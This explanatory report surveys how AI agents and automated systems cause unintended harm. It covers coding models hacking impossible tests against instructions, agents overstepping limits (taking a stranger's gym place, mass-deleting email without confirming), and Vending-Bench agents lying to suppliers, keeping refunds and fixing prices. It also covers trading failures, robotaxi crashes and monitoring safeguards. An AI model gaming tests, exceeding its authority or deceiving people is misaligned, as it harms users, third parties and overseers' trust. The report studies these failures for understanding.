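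This objection is partly right. Users have far fewer wishes to spell out when a model can infer unstated ones, and telling a model not to hack can help. In Anthropic's impossible coding tests, such an instruction lowered Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 37.5% to 20.0%.

A model can represent an intention correctly and still act against it. Even when the prompt stated the intention outright, Opus 4.6 hacked in 37.5% of the coding tests, down from 45.0% without that instruction. In a separate set of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, it hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation for the hacking that occurred despite the instruction.

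Bird's agent also knew why the booking system should have refused such requests, but it had still broken the gym's rules. When Bird told it to, it wrote to the software company's support staff, explaining the flaw and suggesting repairs.

Gui argues that models learn the shortcut in training. A coding model is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests. When the tests don't match what the programmer wants, training still rewards any program that passes. If some training tasks accidentally contain the answer, a model gets the same reward for finding it as for working it out, and understanding better what people want would not change that.

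The models' written reasoning gives mixed evidence on this. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the hacks by models that show their reasoning came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was an efficient way to work. In the empty-file case, the stated reason was that time was short and a valid submission took priority. The model may have misjudged what its user would accept, or the stated reason may have been an excuse, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its action.

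Some failures come from missing information. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small text puzzles with a visible score and a second, hidden score for safety. Leading models often did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. The models had to guess the safety goal, so this is weaker evidence than hacking against an explicit instruction. In one puzzle, models seemed to allow people to interrupt them safely, but only because they had misunderstood the puzzle. Further training didn't fix the failures in smaller models, which settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

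Understanding what a user wants is also not enough by itself. Bird may not have thought about the other people on the waiting list when he typed his request, so even a system that satisfied his wishes perfectly would still need some reason to respect theirs.

### Side-effect penalties and asking first

A side-effect penalty lowers a system's score for changing parts of the world that its goal doesn't mention. One proposal, by Armstrong and Levinstein in 2017, compares the likely state of the world with what it would have been if the system had never existed, and penalises large differences. Designers then don't have to list everything the system should leave alone.

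In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a perfect version of this works. If the robot leaves every omitted quality exactly as it was, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true value rises. Suppose the travel company spends 60 hours on selling and 30 on helping, with 10 hours idle. The software can use the idle time to raise selling to 70 hours, which lifts true value from 7.50 to 7.65, but then it has to stop. The restriction keeps it from reaching the best split, which would give 7.82. If the company instead spent 90 hours on selling and 10 on helping, with no idle time, the software could change nothing, even though the customers badly need more help.

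Real systems face a harder problem, because the list of things to leave alone is long and nobody knows all of it. A penalty for any effect on other people might have protected the stranger at the gym, but it would also discourage the agent from taking the last free place in a class, which is fair. Telling these cases apart requires a rule about queues, so designers again have to write down what people value. Penalising only what the agent can't undo would be simpler and would have protected the stranger's place, but it would also discourage the agent from buying any non-refundable ticket.

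Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a robot can keep improving true value if its users regularly update its goal to target whichever qualities matter most at the time. At 90/10, the travel company would tell its software to add hours of help, since another hour of help is worth about nine times as much as another hour of selling. In the model, combining these updates with a perfect limit on side effects leads to the best possible outcome.

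The guarantee for updates alone holds only if the robot never wastes resources and never sacrifices one quality without gaining another. Without that assumption, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their corrections. Wiener's factory did not meet the speed requirement, because the bottles piled up faster than the news reached its owner.

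Asking for clarification is the everyday version of such updates. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other people are involved. An instruction to ask first may not be enough. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk instead. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Like the €400 limit on the flight to Vienna, her instruction was only text that no software enforced.

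Even if an agent reliably asks for approval, its request can omit an important detail, as can a preview of an oracle's plan. If the agent had asked Bird whether to move him up the waiting list, he would presumably have said yes without learning that another customer would lose a place.

Some of the most effective protection therefore lies outside the model. When Thaman checked each step of the work more strictly and limited which files the agents could reach, hacking fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The gym could similarly have made its software refuse any attempt to cancel another customer's place, whatever the agent's instructions were. Such measures work only against actions that somebody has thought to block, and Thaman expects them to become less effective as models find subtler exploits, so their maintainers would have to keep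 improving them.

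## AI systems in markets, firms and payments

Finance has the longest experience with limits outside the software, because programs have traded shares for decades with nobody approving each order. Its history shows several ways that programs can cause economic harm nobody intended. One program can repeat a mistake faster than people can find it. Programs owned by different firms can react to one another and produce a result none of the firms wanted. Pricing programs can also settle on prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms using them.

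### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a ruling by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, traces how this router lost the firm more than $460 million.

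The router still contained code for a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter in that code tracked how many shares the router had traded. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time, the counter stopped it after the tenth purchase. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old feature, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

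In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the old feature and reused the same software switch to turn it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on the old code, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

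Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the account growing and couldn't quickly work out why. They then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code too.

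### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Knight's fault began inside one firm, but two years earlier programs belonging to many firms had together sent the US stock market down and back up within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). This account uses the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

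Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting E-Mini buy orders had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

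High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, probably bought the first batch. They seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they began to sell. Their heavy trading also raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If these firms pass an extra 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, the 9% rule adds 900 contracts to the next minute's sales, even though no new buyer has arrived. The program used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, which was a bad measure in a panic.

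The E-Mini lost about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45. In the next few seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, yet ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price soon began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

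Trading in some individual shares then broke down. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, so that staff could check why. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids as low as a penny, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

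No single program explains the crash. The fund had once sold a similar or larger amount without causing a crash, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides based on trading records, counts 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 traders in the E-Mini that day and concludes that they didn't cause the crash. Their reactions probably made it worse. Testing any one of these programs alone would probably not have revealed the danger, because it lay in how they responded to one another.

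### What carries over to AI agents

Both programs were simple algorithms. Knight's router followed fixed rules, and the mutual fund's program applied one percentage. Neither could plan or process language, so their failures are weak evidence of how an AI agent would choose to act. They do show what can happen when any software spends money faster than people can check the spending.

An AI agent might have avoided some of these mistakes. An agent selling the fund's contracts could have noticed the falling price and stopped, and one monitoring Knight's inbox could have flagged the 97 emails. Agents built on language models are far too slow for high-frequency trading, since a single decision can take several seconds.

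In other respects agents would be harder to manage. Knight could have found its fault by running the old code once after moving the counter. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so passing a test is weaker evidence that the next run will go well. If a million customers use copies of the same agent, the copies may also react to news in the same way at the same time. None of them would be selling billions of dollars of assets, so no single order would look unusual.

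### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition normally keeps prices down because a firm can win customers by undercutting its rival. Economists call a pair of prices competitive, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither firm could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. Both firms could earn more by charging the price a monopolist would choose, but each would then be tempted to undercut the other.

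One simulated market, which several studies use, makes the temptation easy to calculate. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. At prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells 100 × *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1) units, where *A* = e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) for each firm. A lower price therefore takes some customers from the rival and brings in others who would have bought nothing. These are the approximate results for one period:

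| Situation | Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Monopoly prices | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Undercutting earns firm 1 an extra 7 for one period. If firm 2 responds with a price cut and both firms end up at competitive prices, firm 1 loses more than 7 in every later period. High prices can last if each firm expects a price cut to start a price war. Human managers can reach this understanding by talking, which is usually illegal, or by watching each other.

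In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that pricing programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each possible action will eventually earn in each situation. The two programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing firms, or about 30 to 33 per period in the table's terms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

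The programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to charge high prices, which would be centuries for a shop that changes its prices once a day. A competitor could also easily exploit such a program, according to earlier work reviewed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). These results show that high prices can emerge without any instruction to collude, but they don't show that the software real firms use produces them.

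Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms seldom reveal what software they use. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing, such as more frequent adjustments. In an early version of the study, adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with only two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by about 28% if both did.

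That pattern would be expected if the software weakened competition. If it only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained too. But the researchers had to guess which stations used the software, and they couldn't inspect it to see whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

Pricing agents built on language models don't need long training. Fish and colleagues put two agents built on GPT-4 in Calvano's simulated market for 300 periods at a time. Before setting each price, an agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, price wars or that the competitor was a program.

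The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. In one, they repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profit, and in the other, they noted that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the one that stressed profit led to much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price. A shop owner could write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

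To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because it shows that their content affected the price. It doesn't show that worry about price wars was the main reason the agents avoided cuts, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans used the phrase "price war". Later checks found similar pricing with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and with pairs of firms using different kinds of pricing agent.

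Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on details of the setup. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, so the competitive price is close to cost. Most ordinary learning algorithms eventually reached that price. Two language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period and received the full history of their competitor's prices. When they received a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

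When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two setups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other charged just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its own price to win back sales, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both agents' prices could stay well above cost. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products also avoided competing, in their case by specialising and dividing the market between them.

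All of the language-model results come from simulations with artificial customers, so we can't use them to estimate how much more anyone is paying today. But some businesses have recently adopted generative AI for pricing, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, according to Fish and colleagues.

### Agents that run a business

A pricing agent only sets prices, but a shopkeeper must also order stock, handle complaints and decide whom to trust. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the products, set the prices and messaged customers, while people stocked the shelves.

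The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to employees who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. These malfunctions cost little because the shop was small and its customers knew it was an experiment.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs. The business then mostly made money, but the agent was still easy to talk into bad ideas. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a future date for a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

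Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, the best result at the time. It also behaved worse than the shopkeeper had. It promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it lied to suppliers about competitors' offers. In a version where several agents ran competing machines and could email one another, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

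Unlike the agents in the pricing experiments, these agents reached an agreement, which they made by email. A human manager who did the same could go to prison in some countries. However, the model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and some of its output suggested that it recognised the simulation. It might act differently with real customers and a more careful instruction. Still, a better business agent is not necessarily a more honest one, since this model made money partly by deceiving people, while the earlier agent in Project Vend lost money by giving in to them.

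### Banks' limits on customers' agents

Personal agents that can shop and pay bills became popular in 2026, and some customers gave them their bank passwords. On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that unvetted agents were accessing US bank accounts and that banks were rushing to contain the risk. Two people familiar with the banks' restrictions on agents confirmed them to Reuters the same day, according to *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* in Gulf News.

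The banks chose different limits. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) compares four firms:

| Firm | Position on outside agents | What it places on the customer or still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from logging in with a customer's password | Read-only data through approved connections; from January 2027, its terms treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own |
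| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Developing connections that let agents read information |
| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but can cut off access at any time | From 24 November 2026, customers bear the risk of whatever their agent does |

A customer who shares a password usually gives the agent access far beyond its authority, because the bank's computers treat the agent as the customer. The bank may also not recognize the authority that the customer did give. A read-only connection enforces a limit on the agent, as the prepaid card would have done for the flight to Vienna.

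Evidence that agents have misused this access is thin. Gulf News, citing Axios, reports that some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users. But Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, had seen no rogue agents on its systems, and there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Schwab's chief executive said his firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week to move money, which is very few for a large broker.

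Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Many current accounts pay around 0.1% interest, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. An agent could move spare cash to the better rate every night, which most people never do. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The Paypers reports in *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) that JPMorgan is testing its own internal tool that moves customers' money to earn more.

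The security worry is real, but these incentives are a reason to be sceptical of any rule that keeps out every agent except the bank's own. Customers benefit when an agent sweeps their cash into a better account. This would endanger the banking system mainly if a great many agents pulled money out of the same bank at once, perhaps because of a false rumour they had all picked up.

### Whether existing safeguards are enough

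Regulators have responded to serious failures in automated trading with new safeguards. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block mistaken orders before they reach the market, cap their exposure and review their controls every year. Brokers also have a strong reason to be careful, because they bear the losses from their own mistakes. A defender of these safeguards can fairly argue that AI agents need the same kind of safeguards and no new theory of control.

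Knight is an awkward example for that defence. Its disaster came after the SEC's rule had taken effect and five months after its chief executive had signed the required certification. The firm's reviewers had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router failed. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. The settlement was small next to the $460 million loss, and even the prospect of such a loss hadn't made Knight careful. Still, the rule described the right precautions. A hard limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the router early, whatever was wrong with its code.

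A bank could set the same kind of limit on an AI agent's payments. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Requiring authorisation would prevent many accidents, as long as customers keep reading what they approve.

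Safeguards from trading work less well elsewhere. A circuit breaker requires a number to monitor and someone who can stop everyone at once. An exchange has both, but nobody can pause all the agents that deal with one another through websites and email. High prices don't trip a breaker either, since they can rise slowly and then stay high. The mutual fund's program could do only one thing, so its owners could have given it a price limit and been fairly sure of the result. An agent that runs a shop can take too many different actions for anyone to set a limit on each.

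Liability is also less clear with personal agents. Knight paid for its mistake because the fault was on its own server. When a personal agent sends money to the wrong place, the cause may be the model, the company that built the agent around it, a misleading website or the customer's vague request. The terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo assign the loss to the customer, who probably knows the least about how the agent works. The bank and the agent's developer would then have less reason to prevent such mistakes.

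Pricing agents pose a legal difficulty because two of them can keep prices high without communicating. Competition authorities could still hold a firm responsible for understanding its software. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But an auditor who read the instructions in their experiment would have found nothing suspicious, and Bichler and colleagues found that knowing both the instructions and the model isn't enough. The auditor would also need to know what price history the agent receives, how often it acts and what kind of competitor it faces. Even then, a competitor could change its software after the audit.

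Banks can make agents identifiable by giving them their own logins, each with a separate spending limit and a record of what the agent did. Schwab's planned connections are a step in that direction. Separate logins would restore much of what regulators relied on in share trading, where every order comes through a known broker. They would do less about an agent with an open-ended job, such as running a shop, because it can do harm by sending an ordinary email to a competitor from the correct account, without spending any money.

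## AI systems in vehicles, robots, laboratories and power grids

Machines are the last of the four channels through which AI systems act. A car crash can't be undone, whereas exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 bad trades after the Flash Crash. Machines also take time to respond. A car at 30 mph travels 44 feet every second, and it keeps moving for a while after the software commands the brakes. The software relies on sensors, which miss things, such as whatever is under the car.

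Some dangerous situations are also too rare to appear in the training data. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. A situation that comes up once in 500 million miles on average would have had a 58% chance of never occurring in that distance. Developers can add rare situations to a simulator, but they can mostly add only those they have thought of.

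### Four ways a command can be unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), based on work by the engineer Nancy Leveson, covers accidents in which every part worked as designed, as well as those caused by a broken part, which is what engineers investigating an accident often look for. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI.

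STPA treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or a program) sends commands to a process, such as the motion of a car, and sensors send information back. The controller chooses commands based on its process model, which is its picture of what the process is currently doing. If that picture is wrong, a normally sensible command can cause harm.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, ask how each command could be unsafe, and work out what might cause that. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which a car's brakes illustrate:

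- The controller doesn't give a command that the situation requires, such as braking at a red light.
- It gives a command that causes danger, such as braking hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long, for example by releasing the brakes before the car has stopped.

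The method identifies possible accidents without estimating how likely they are, and two teams analysing the same system may produce different lists. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used it to study coding agents inside an imaginary AI company. They concluded that a correct intervention can be useless if it comes late. They also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for agents that work fast; on the road, people may have only a few seconds to intervene.

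### The Cruise crash, 2 October 2023

On a Monday night in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) builds a single timeline from the reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Its software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed in front of it. She then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths the software predicted for her and the car in that lane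 were consistent with a collision, but it wasn't programmed to account for the possibility that the two might collide.

After the other car hit her, she entered the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds from impact. Immediate braking would have kept the robotaxi from hitting her. The software commanded the brakes about half a second later, after the robotaxi had travelled another 14 feet.

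The car stopped for a twentieth of a second. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it began to pull the car over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. The woman's body held the car back, which made a wheel spin. The software registered the spin as a problem with the car's movement and brought the car to a gradual stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

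All four kinds of unsafe control action occurred within about 17 seconds:

| Unsafe control action | In the Cruise crash |
|---|---|
| Not given | No command to slow down while the pedestrian was crossing the car's lane |
| Wrongly given | A command to pull over with the pedestrian under the car |
| Mistimed | A brake command half a second later than necessary |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A full stop that lasted a twentieth of a second, then seven seconds of pulling over |

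Exponent found no hardware or software fault, but the car's process model was wrong. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software didn't identify them as part of a trapped person. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and stopped to check.

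Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again. This would probably have kept it from dragging the woman, but would not have prevented the first impact.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), part of a slower control loop, can suspend a company's permits but depends partly on the company to report what its cars have done. According to a statement by Cruise, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

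Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers almost none of the two companies' dealings with each other. This is a reason to be cautious about its account of who was to blame within the companies. It matters less for the timeline, which is damaging to Cruise and comes mostly from the car's own data.

### The San Francisco blackout, 20 December 2025

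Waymo's cars caused trouble during a power cut in San Francisco when many of them needed approval from remote staff at once. A fire at a substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that it could go. The company had introduced this precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

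The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that requests far exceeded their usual level from about 5 p.m. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. These delays occur even though each car is behaving as cautiously as its designers intended.

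The filing reports 829 Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dark traffic signals didn't cause all of those stops, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars. The summary also says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

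*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another before more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

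Human drivers also get confused at dark traffic signals, but they don't all have to wait for an answer from the same office. Suppose each of 829 cars independently has a 1% chance of stalling in a given hour. About eight will stall in an average hour, and more than 20 almost never will. If one shared fault instead has a 1% chance of stalling the whole fleet, the average is the same, but all 829 cars stall together about once every 100 hours. A city can cope with eight stalled cars every hour much more easily than with 829 at once. Trading programs that react to the same market signal can also fail together, as they did in the Flash Crash.

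Shared software also makes repairs faster. After the blackout, Waymo sent its whole fleet an update for power cuts and added an alert for sudden jumps in requests. It can now mark a blacked-out area so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next blackout, but they may do little in an earthquake. Koopman said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

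On 11 November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after three of them entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway, despite fixes made after similar incidents in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Nobody was hurt. A week later, several of the company's cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 23 November that Waymo had stopped its service there as more storms approached.

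### What the crash rates show

These failures came from a fleet that appears to crash much less than human drivers do. According to Waymo's figures up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

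Waymo calculates these figures itself, although it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes enough data for others to check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Its advantage was almost as large over drivers of new cars with modern safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by Teoh and colleagues that found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.

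Jang's study compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, while human drivers are in each position equally often. This fits with the software being better at keeping its distance, although a car that brakes abruptly could produce the same pattern.

Jang also found a bias in favour of driverless cars. About half of those that crashed had nobody inside who could be hurt. This explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. It can't explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, since having no passengers doesn't make a crash safer for people outside the car.

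Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. It provides little evidence about freeways, which the comparison leaves out, or about other companies' software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver.

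Crash rates also leave out some of the harm. A stalled car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes doesn't count as a crash. A fleet that rarely crashes can still disrupt a city on a day when many of its cars stall, so regulators need to know both how often the cars crash and how many could stop working at once.

### Robots, laboratories and power grids

A robot model is similar to driving software but has to handle a greater variety of objects and tasks. It takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plates in the sink", and outputs movement commands many times a second. Developers train such models partly on recordings of people guiding robots through chores. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data, though the robots still made mistakes. A person nearby can usually stop a slow, light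 robot in time, but it is harder to stop a machine strong enough to lift an adult.

Self-driving laboratories can often allow more time for checks. People still choose the goal, supply the chemicals and repair the equipment. The four kinds of unsafe control action also apply here. For example, a reaction can go wrong if the software adds two chemicals in the wrong order or leaves a heater on too long. But the software works with a known list of chemicals in a closed space, so engineers can fit the heater with a cut-out that works regardless of the software's commands.

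Industrial control offers a useful model for dividing work between AI systems, simpler controllers and people. In 2018, Google began letting an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system used readings from thousands of sensors to choose the settings that should save the most energy. A local controller checked those settings against fixed limits, and staff could return to ordinary control at any time. This arrangement suits cooling because buildings warm up slowly, but it wouldn't have helped in the Cruise crash, where the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

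Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from moment to moment, so simple automatic devices disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second. Control-room staff make the slower decisions, such as which power stations to run, and AI helps them mostly by forecasting demand and the output of wind and solar farms.

Even advisory software can do great harm if people rely on it and it fails without their noticing. In August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company stopped working, and for more than an hour its operators didn't realise they were no longer receiving alarms. They had the authority to act, but their understanding of the grid's condition was out of date, and they missed the early signs of a failure that eventually cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

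AI can also affect the grid from outside the control room. Suppose a million electric cars use the same charging software, and each draws 7 kilowatts. If the software starts them all the moment the price drops, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors, even though no single charger is doing anything unusual. Designers who anticipate this problem can spread out the jump by giving each car a random delay of up to an hour.

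### Whether physical limits hold software back

Software can copy itself in minutes, but it can't run without chips and electricity, and people build and maintain the equipment that supplies both. Some sceptics of catastrophic AI risk think this strongly limits what any program could do against people's wishes. They argue that workers could refuse to help and technicians could cut off the electricity. A system that harmed the people who keep power stations running would also soon lose its own electricity supply. This argument is narrower than the view that intelligence doesn't bring power, because it concerns only the need for labour and materials.

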